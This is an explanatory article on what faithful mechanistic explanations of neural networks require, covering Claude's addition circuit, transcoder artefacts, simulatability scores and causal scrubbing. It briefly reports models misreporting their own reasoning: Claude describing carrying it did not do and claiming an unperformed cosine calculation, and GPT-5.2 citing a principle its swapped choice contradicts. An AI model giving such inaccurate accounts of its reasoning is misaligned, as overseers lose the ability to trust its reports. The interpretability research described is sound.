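# Faithful explanations of model behaviour: what they must include and how short they can be

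## What is a mechanistic explanation of a model's behaviour?

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network explains how the network's internal parts, and the interactions between them, produce its behaviour. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI systems. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well, rather than writing its inner workings by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand what those numbers compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out.

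Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who coined it in 2020 to distinguish the study of a model's inner workings from methods that highlight which pixels of an image mattered to a classifier. They find four uses of "mechanistic", some broad enough to cover any research on AI interpretability. In the strictest technical use, an explanation is mechanistic if it identifies the intermediate steps inside the network that cause the input to produce the output. Recording a model's answers to many inputs does not qualify, nor does finding a correlation between activity inside the network and a property of the input.

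It would be simpler to ask the model how it reached its answer, if its account were reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

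The computation traced inside the model looks different and runs along two main paths at once. One path works with rough sizes, so something near 36 plus something near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The paths then combine to give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. Nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues found the same parts at work when they traced the conversational version of the question, so the model had not simply switched methods. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition and learning to add in separate ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training adjusted its weights, and nothing forced the explanation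 to match the method.

The model's account of itself is plausible because it is coherent, describes a method that works, and ends at the correct answer. To be faithful, an explanation must also describe how the network really works. Both accounts of 36 + 59 predict the output 95, so telling them apart requires intervening inside the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Circuit Tracing* by reversing the activity of chosen parts. When they suppressed the parts that register the final 6 of 36, the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. The match is partly luck. Suppressing the 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, and they warn against reading much into the exact digits. The firmer result is that the paths for the last digit and the rough size are largely independent. Interfering with last digits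 left the estimate of size mostly intact, and interfering with the rough sizes did not affect the last-digit path. In longhand addition the tens column depends on the carry from the ones column, so this independence counts against the model's claim that it carried the 1.

A model's description of its own reasoning is sometimes accurate. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude wrote out its steps for a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, and researchers found internal activity representing the intermediate step it described. When a problem needed the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers planted known representations inside models and then asked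 the models about their mental states. The answers matched what had been planted often enough to support a limited, functional kind of introspection, strongest in the most capable models tested. Knowing whether a particular self-report is accurate still requires inspecting the model's internals.

### The parts of a network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the results of the layers before it. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how strongly one part of the model influences another. They stay the same from one input to the next. An activation is the value that a part takes on a particular input. The transformer, the design behind current language models, has two kinds of layers. One kind contains neurons, small units that add up their weighted inputs and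 pass the total through a simple nonlinear function, processing information at one token's position at a time. The other contains attention heads, which move information between positions. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some heads find an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it.

The loss measures how far off a model's predictions are, and training reduces it. Researchers also use it to see which parts of a trained model matter. In an ablation, they replace a part's activity with zero, an average, or a value from another input, and see what changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the blocks of neurons they tested each time the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of that activity therefore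 makes little difference to the average prediction, though an average can hide a large effect on a few inputs.

Many neurons appear to have several functions, so they are not natural units for an explanation. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading account of this has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept across many of them. To separate the concepts, researchers trained second networks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, where a feature is a learned unit that is inactive most of the time and often represents something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a kind of word. A transcoder instead learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation.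 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders because each feature of a sparse autoencoder typically combines a great many neurons, and tracing a computation through all of them produces a result too large to follow.

The tracing is meant to find a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The two paths for 36 + 59 form a circuit of transcoder features, drawn from a dictionary of 30 million. A researcher labelled some of these features "the sum is near 92". The features belong to the substitute model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a traced circuit as a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gains support only when interventions in the real model have the predicted effects.

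Recent work has reopened the question of whether a mechanistic explanation needs features or can use neurons directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output and finds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Legible neurons would remove one source of error, because the explanation would not depend on a substitute for them, but they would not make it short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, 2026) finds that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions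 almost unchanged.

### One output, a range of inputs, or the whole network

"Why did the model do that?" can be a request for different kinds of explanation. The narrowest kind explains a single output, such as the 95 that followed 36 + 59. The circuit above is an explanation of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues hold the attention patterns from that prompt fixed, so their account covers what information moved between tokens but not why. Even for single outputs, their method gives them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

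A broader explanation covers a behaviour over a whole range of inputs, such as how the model adds any two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activity of individual features across all 10,000 such sums, so that a label like "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" can be checked. Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-and-9 feature active outside arithmetic exercises. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model was predicting the minute at which an observation would end. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was in effect adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. How the model determines that such passages call for addition remains unexplained.

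When an explanation covers a range of inputs, we can also count its failures. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the drop to a feature associated with refusal, which turned the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that feature brought accuracy back to 93%. An explanation that names this feature therefore accounts for most of the drop but leaves the remaining seven percentage points unexplained.

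The most ambitious target is to explain every part of the network on every input. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully understanding a network's mechanisms was historically the primary aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which has since moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). These targets are distinct, because a correct diagram of how the model computes 36 + 59 may fail on 36 + 58, and a correct account of all two-digit addition would still leave nearly everything else the model does unexplained.

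### The task and what the network learned

An explanation of a task is easily mistaken for an explanation of the network that performs it. The carrying method explains why 95 is the right answer, whether it comes from a pocket calculator, a child or Claude, but not how any of them arrived at it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed limit, as on a clock face. People might do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

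Two models that both add correctly may not share a method either. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) studies Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and describes a staged, algorithm-like process in which information about different aspects of the sum becomes readable at different layers. This seems more orderly than Claude's parallel estimates, but the evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information out of activations. A probe can read information that the model never uses, so some of the apparent difference between the models could come from the methods used to study them.

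What a network learns also depends on how it is built, and for addition there is a short argument that shows it. Suppose a single feature is to detect that two numbers sum to 5, and that it works in one step, by adding a contribution *a*(*x*) from the first number to a contribution *b*(*y*) from the second and switching on when the total is above zero. It must switch on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Adding those two totals gives

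*a*(1) + *b*(4) + *a*(2) + *b*(3),

which is also what one gets by adding the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The combined amount is positive, so at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must switch the feature on as well, although they sum to 4 and 6. A general detector for "the sum is 5" is therefore impossible in one step. Ameisen and colleagues take this to be why the model has features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as the one for 6 and 9: they are the intermediate step that the architecture demands. No description of addition as a task would lead anyone to expect them.

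The difference between the task and the learned method is clearest when the method fails. Sharkey and colleagues mention an image model that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. "It recognises fish" and "it recognises fingers around a fish" predict the same label on most holiday photographs, but they could predict different labels for a fish photographed in open water. A quirk is a systematic behaviour of this sort, often an error, that the simple account of what a model does fails to predict.

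Chatbots sometimes invent facts about real people, and Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism in Claude that can cause this. Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and a feature for familiar names switches that default off. It therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. If a name is familiar but Claude has no other information on the person, the feature can still switch off the refusal, and Claude then gives a plausible but false answer. When the researchers activated the feature artificially, Claude stated quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The simpler account, that Claude answers questions about people it has information on and declines the rest, doesn't explain these errors.

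### Short enough to use, exact enough to be true

An explanation of the network could be exact but useless. A printout of all the weights, with instructions for multiplying them, leaves nothing out but gives a reader no understanding. A table of the model's answers to all 10,000 two-digit sums would predict each of those answers without describing any mechanism. "It adds the numbers" is short, and right about the output whenever the model is right, but it would be equally true of a model that used the carrying method. The account with two paths is more specific than "it adds the numbers", but leaves out details that the full set of weights includes.

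Ameisen and colleagues report that the full graph of influences between features can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Their pruning procedure typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand until the result fits in a diagram.

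Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that complete explanations of a complicated causal system would be burdensome and even counterproductive, and that a simpler causal model can be a faithful simplification of a detailed one. Much then depends on which details are left out. For example, "Claude answers when it has the facts and declines when it does not" summarises most of Claude's replies about people well, but it omits the detail that explains the false biographies, which is that the switch between answering and declining responds to familiarity.

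## What must an explanation match and contain to be faithful?

What a faithful explanation can leave out depends on what it has to match. Researchers use "faithful" for three increasingly strict standards. Counterfactual simulatability requires an explanation to help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation to produce the same outputs as the model. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires it to go through the same intermediate steps.

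### Helping an observer predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured simulatability for the explanations that chatbots give of their own answers. They asked a model for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for its reasons. A second model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer and guessed what the first model would say about a similar patient, whose description differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

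(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores one third, and one that makes the predictor worse has a negative score.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to just under 37%. The explanations were informative, but they gave less than half of the possible improvement. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the gap. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the measured score was 35.6%, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%.

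The related inputs have to be close to the original, or predicting the model's answers will require information that the explanation had no reason to include. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would need to know what it believes about dollar bills, which an honest explanation of the hummingbird answer would not include.

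Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the unrelated models' explanations still scored between 28% and 33%. A sensible reason for the answer, written without access to the model's internals, can therefore provide most of the predictive value, so a good simulatability score is only weak evidence that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

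It is also an average, and between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

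### The same outputs and the same steps

An explanation that is behaviourally faithful over some set of inputs gives the same output as the model on those inputs, but it may still describe the wrong method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points to sorting algorithms, a standard example of different procedures that produce the same result. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps those that are out of order. It turns the list 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. Selection sort swaps the smallest number into first place, then the next smallest into second place, and so on, so it sorts the same list in one swap. The two procedures give the same output on every list and differ only in their intermediate states. Even those can be the same on some lists. Both procedures turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3, so matching the steps on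 one input is not enough to identify the method.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic faithfulness in terms of both steps and a range of inputs. An explanation has what the paper calls explanatory faithfulness to a model over a distribution of inputs *D* to the extent that the intermediate activations *s*ᵢ it gives for each layer *i* closely match the model's own activations *x*ᵢ on inputs from *D*. The explanation should be "runnable", meaning detailed enough that someone could turn it into a program, and its stages should be "locatable" in the model. Longhand addition with carrying is runnable, but researchers could not locate its carry in Claude's computation of 36 + 59.

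An explanation usually also includes a claim about what the activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for such claims from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must correlate with the property they supposedly represent, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to change the activations so that they misrepresent the property, with a predictable effect on the model. Probes establish only the correlation. The swap that moved Claude's predicted year from 1995 to 1998 tested the other two criteria, because it made the model treat a 6 and a 9 as two 9s.

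They set four further conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must be about the network itself, not the software around it, such as a search tool or a program that runs several models together. It must also refer to real things inside the network, trace causes step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false.

A weakness of defining faithfulness in terms of layers is that engineers choose the layers. A computation that takes three layers in one network may take one in another, and known circuits run across layers, so the units of an explanation need not line up with them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the explainer divide the model into any parts that, together with their connections, make up the whole. For each part, the explainer builds a working version from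 the explanation and measures the distance between what the real part does and what the rebuilt part does. The explanation is faithful up to a tolerance ε if that distance is at most ε for every part it covers. This rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every part of every network but is not enough to rebuild any of them.

Gauderis and colleagues note that an explanation which gets every component exactly right must also get the overall behaviour right. If small errors are allowed in each component, they can grow. Suppose each stage adds an error of up to ε and multiplies any error it receives by up to 2. After two stages the output can be off by 3ε, and after ten by 1,023ε. An explanation can therefore be nearly right about every component and still predict the wrong output, so both the components and the overall output need checking.

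The explainer also chooses the inputs over which to measure the distance. Researchers can use natural data to check whether the explanation fits the model's ordinary operation. To check whether it identifies the right causes, they can use data from interventions that alter the model's activations, as in tests such as causal scrubbing.

This framework measures what an explanation misses by the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model. For example, suppose "it adds the two numbers" gives a model's answer on all but ten of the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. Identifying each exception takes about 13 bits and giving the model's wrong answer takes nearly 8 more, so the whole correction takes roughly 210 bits. A table of all 10,000 answers would take about 76,000. The 210 bits correct only the outputs, and correcting the account of the steps would take more.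 Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the simplest explanation that reaches it.

No formula sets that minimum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept an error that would invalidate a safety guarantee.

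### A substitute that memorised what the network did not

Olah's toy model shows how an explanation can fit the data closely and still have the mechanism wrong. The network in it computes absolute values. ReLU, a common choice for the nonlinear function in a neuron, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. For each coordinate *x*ᵢ of the input, the network has two ReLU neurons and adds their outputs:

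*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ).

If *x*ᵢ is −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. No coordinate affects any other. Olah specified the network exactly, so any account of it can be checked against a known mechanism.

Olah trained transcoders to predict *y* from *x* while keeping few features active. Each coordinate of the input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and on such data the transcoder recovered the network's own neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one point, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training inputs. The transcoder now grew a feature that adds

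*p* · ReLU(λ(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − *b*)

to the output. Take λ = 1 and *b* = 2 as an illustration. On *p* the three coordinates sum to 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the feature outputs *p*, which is correct. When only one coordinate is active the sum is at most 1, and the feature stays off. Meanwhile the ordinary features for the three coordinates had shifted so that they no longer responded to *p*. Anyone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network had memorised this point, but the network treats *p* like any other input.

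The transcoder learns this memorising feature only if its training data repeats the point *p* and training penalises it for activating many features. The network's own method needs three active neurons for *p*, while the memorising feature can reproduce the output by itself, so it lowers the penalty every time *p* comes up. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether the feature appeared.

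Real models very likely memorise some of their training data, and a feature of this kind would then be faithful. One cannot tell from the feature alone whether the model has memorised the data. The feature has a clear meaning, and the transcoder's error on its training data is low. The feature even comes close to satisfying the layer-based definition if one compares only the layer's inputs and outputs, and only on that data. Olah had expected some protection because a transcoder replaces one step of the model at a time, which limits how far its method can diverge from the model's, but in the toy model the two diverge within a single step.

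A small change to the input shows the difference. If *x*₂ drops from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become 1, 0.9 and 1. The memorising feature, with the numbers above, gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, because it responds only to the sum.

### Matching sensitivities, and why not exactly

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of these sensitivities, where each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input. At *p*, the network's Jacobian for the first three coordinates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, since each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature's Jacobian has ones in all nine places, so six of its nine sensitivities are wrong even though its outputs at *p* match the network's exactly.

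Olah therefore added a penalty for the squared differences between the two tables, which would be 6 in this example. Computing the full tables would take a huge amount of computation in practice, so the method nudges the input in random directions and compares the responses, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three affected coordinates stayed slightly distorted.

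One reason to compare Jacobians rather than weights is that different weights can compute the same function. Reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, changes the weights but not the Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian at a given input is a sum of contributions from the neurons active on that input, so Jacobians across many inputs also show which neurons are active together. A transcoder can still match the Jacobian unfaithfully by adding barely active features with large weights, which increase the sparsity penalty only slightly but have a large effect on the Jacobian.

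Olah thinks an exact match would be the wrong aim for real models because of superposition. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When only that feature is active, the Jacobian should contain one strong component for the feature and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons help to represent. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would copy the interference along with the mechanism. How much mismatch to accept for this reason depends on how much superposition there is, and the neuron studies by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap suggest that there may be less than researchers had assumed. Olah has low confidence in the whole argument and demonstrates it only on the toy network.

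Olah also separates faithfulness from simplicity. A transcoder might describe a smooth curve of related concepts using a great many separate features. If the approximation is good, the reader must work harder but still learns something true, whereas they would learn something false from a feature like the one for *p*.

### Choosing between explanations that fit

In the toy model, a preference for simplicity helped produce the error. Philosophers of science nevertheless count simplicity among the explanatory virtues, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply a dozen of these virtues to interpretability. They treat two as essential: an explanation must be falsifiable and causal-mechanistic. They give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary when choosing between explanations that meet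 both requirements.

Fruitfulness differs from accuracy in the data it concerns. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observations its author had, and fruitfulness is the probability it gives to observations that came later. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*.

GPT-5.2's account of the two dilemmas fails this test. The principle of not taking active measures would fit both choices with the added exception "unless that would save women". The rule "It saves the women" also fits both and is shorter. Two choices are very little evidence, though, and testing whether either rule is fruitful would require new dilemmas.

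There is less agreement on how to measure simplicity. One can count the things an explanation mentions, count the bits needed to write it down, or measure the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Counting active features favours the memorising feature whenever *p* appears. Counting bits also includes the bits needed to describe the extra feature, so it would favour memorisation only if *p* came up often enough to save more bits than that description adds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that for sparse autoencoders, switching from counting active features to counting bits reduced the unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

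They find that no current method is strong on every virtue. Some features in a sparse autoencoder have little effect on the model's later computation, so a researcher can add them to an explanation or drop them at will, which makes the explanation easy to vary. Circuit studies tend to treat each task separately, even when two tasks share components. They rate compact proofs highest. This method turns an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy, and a good explanation yields a high minimum with little computation. When they wrote, nobody knew how to obtain useful guarantees like this for much larger models.

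### Does more detail make an explanation better?

Philosophers of biology were debating omitted detail in explanations long before researchers tried to explain transformers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many of them accept, which is that a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. A clinical trial can show that a drug cures a disease without revealing the drug's mechanism of action.

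Philosophers disagree about how much an explanation should say about the parts. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse included channels that open and close in the cell membrane, but did not specify the molecules that open and close them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Craver therefore concluded that the model was only a "mechanism sketch". On this view, an ideal explanation includes all the relevant detail. Critics such as Robert Batterman, Collin Rice and Mazviita Chirimuuta reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least not make it worse.

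Michael Strevens gives a procedure for deciding what an explanation can leave out. He starts with a full physical account of how a rock broke a window, then removes or weakens every premise he can while the rest still entails that the window broke. This removes the rock's exact shape, which affects only how the glass shattered, and keeps the facts that made a difference to whether it shattered. He does not allow weakening that merges rocks and sonic booms into a single vague cause, because the underlying physical processes are too dissimilar.

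Levy and Bechtel, in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, defend another kind of omission. Some systems behave as they do because of the pattern of connections between their parts, and an explanation can describe that pattern without specifying the parts. The near independence of Claude's two addition paths is one such pattern, whatever features each path contains.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans imply. Craver does not hold that every added detail improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he grants that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details. He and David Kaplan defend the modest claim that some details about the mechanism are necessary. Both sides want the relevant details, and which details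 are relevant depends on the phenomenon. The shape of the rock, for example, is relevant if the question is why the window broke into exactly these pieces.

For a neural network, changing the range of inputs changes the phenomenon to be explained. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an error in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone sticks a written label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this error. A map of the pixels that influenced the answer would highlight the label, but would not explain why the model relied on it. Researchers found the explanation in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Strevens's procedure would remove this dual response from an explanation covering only unlabelled photographs, where it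 makes little difference, but it is the most important fact in an explanation that also covers labelled objects.

Strevens's standard suits networks better than the demand for as much detail as possible, which would end in a printout of the weights. But it is safe only if the explainer says which inputs the procedure covered, because researchers usually look for difference-makers by their average effect, which can miss the parts behind rare errors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend studying unexpected behaviour in edge cases, because breakdowns can distinguish between algorithms that agree elsewhere. They also reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation. On either view the memorising feature is wrong, because it gives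 wrong predictions about interventions.

### A checklist

A claim that an explanation is faithful should come with six pieces of information. The first two are the mechanism's parts and their organisation, which the definition of a mechanism requires. The third is the intermediate states, which distinguish the mechanism from other procedures with the same outputs. The fourth is the range of inputs covered, because an explanation is faithful only over some range. The fifth is a list of known exceptions, because an average score hides them. The sixth is the size of the unexplained remainder, because every explanation shorter than the weights is accurate only to within some tolerance. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 meets this standard fairly well, and the table shows where it lacks detail.

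| What to state | The account of 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Parts | Transcoder features, which belong to a substitute for the model |
| Organisation | Two largely independent paths, one for rough size and one for the last digit, which then combine |
| Intermediate states | "The sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5", supported by interventions in the real model |
| Range of inputs | One prompt, with its attention patterns held fixed; the plots of single features cover all 10,000 sums |
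| Known exceptions | Suppressing the 9 gave 91, where the account predicts 92 |
| Unexplained remainder | Pruning typically loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, and the substitute's own errors add to this |

An explanation must include these entries together, because an explainer can improve one at the expense of another. Narrowing the range to a single prompt removes most exceptions. Listing every exception eliminates the remainder, but if there are thousands of them, the explanation becomes a table of answers. Adding parts also shrinks the remainder, but some of those parts may be like the feature for *p*, which fitted the data but corresponded to nothing in the network.

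## How is faithfulness tested, and what do the scores miss?

Researchers usually test an explanation by changing the parts of the model that should be irrelevant if the explanation is true, then checking whether the behaviour persists. A thorough test makes all these changes at once, because a network can often tolerate one change but not several. In *Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general procedure so that researchers could test explanations mechanically instead of judging each one by eye.

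### Causal scrubbing

The researcher first writes the model as a graph whose nodes are computations and whose connections show which computation feeds into which. The hypothesis is a second, usually much smaller graph. Each of its nodes corresponds to a node in the model and specifies what that node computes. Any part of the model without a counterpart in the hypothesis counts as irrelevant.

Suppose a model reads three numbers and predicts a yes-or-no label. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the same for the second number, and part D checks whether at least one of them passed. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another part, C, are irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so if the hypothesis is true, A's activation on the second input should be an equally good substitute for its activation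 on the first. B's activation on the second input should not be, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements together:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the model's output.
2. For each relevant part that feeds into the current one, pick a random input that agrees with the reference on whatever that part supposedly computes. Use this input as the new reference and repeat the step further back.
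3. For the irrelevant parts, use activations from a random input.
4. Run the model on these replacements and compare its output with the correct answer for the original reference input.

Every path through the model gets its own copy of the input, so one part of the model may run on one input while another runs on a different one. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many reference inputs, and it should be close to the model's ordinary loss if the hypothesis is true.

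*Causal Scrubbing* treats a part as irrelevant if its activation carries no task-relevant information about the current input. This is a different claim from saying that the model would work just as well without the part. The replacement activation therefore comes from another real input, so it keeps all its usual properties except its connection to the right answer.

The score is

loss recovered = (*L*ₛₕᵤff − *L*ₛ꜀ᵣᵤb) / (*L*ₛₕᵤff − *L*ₘₒdₑₗ),

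where *L*ₘₒdₑₗ is the ordinary loss, *L*ₛ꜀ᵣᵤb is the scrubbed loss and *L*ₛₕᵤff is the loss when the researcher shuffles the correct answers, so that each output is marked against the answer to some other input. The shuffled loss is the baseline because it matches the emptiest possible hypothesis, that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. Although the score looks like a fraction, it can be negative or exceed 100%.

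### Induction in a small language model

Induction is the copying behaviour in which a model that has read "ABABA" predicts "B". If a story mentions Mr. Dursley and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley". *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a test of the standard account of this behaviour in a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no neurons. On this account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so "ley" is marked with "urs". When the model reaches the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer finds the token with that mark, "ley", and copies it.

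An attention head matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, which determines how much it copies from each, and the values are what it copies. The standard account implies that the induction heads' queries and values come directly from the tokens and their keys come from the previous-token head.

The researchers measured the loss at tokens where induction tends to help. It was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on unrelated text, so they used 0.213 as the baseline instead of a shuffled loss. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the difference, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, the three claims recovered 35%.

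The researchers then looked for the missing information. Other first-layer heads also attend to the current and previous tokens, and including their average effect raised the score to 62%. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, perhaps because the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, and leaving these and the previous-token head unaltered raised the score to 91%.

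They preferred a final version that recovered only 86%. In this version, the heads that attend to copies of the current token behave as if they attended only to the current token, which is a more specific claim about what those heads contribute. The induction heads in this small model therefore do roughly what the standard account describes, but draw on several more sources of information.

### A 72% score that loses to a constant guess

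The other original test used a transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each, and classifies 99.99% of random sequences correctly. A sequence is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. Researchers had concluded that two heads output whether the first condition holds and a third outputs whether the second does.

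This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss, and 93% once Chan and colleagues added that the two counting heads also check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket. The sequence ")(()" has equal numbers of each bracket, so under the simpler hypothesis its activations could replace those of a balanced sequence, but the counting heads treat it as unbalanced because it starts with a closing bracket. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* notes that the 88% alone would not have made it clear that anything was missing.

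The score fell as they specified how the heads get their information:

| What the researchers tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unaltered model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads report the checks | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with the source of the count specified | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with the source of the running check specified | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
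| Both sources specified | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
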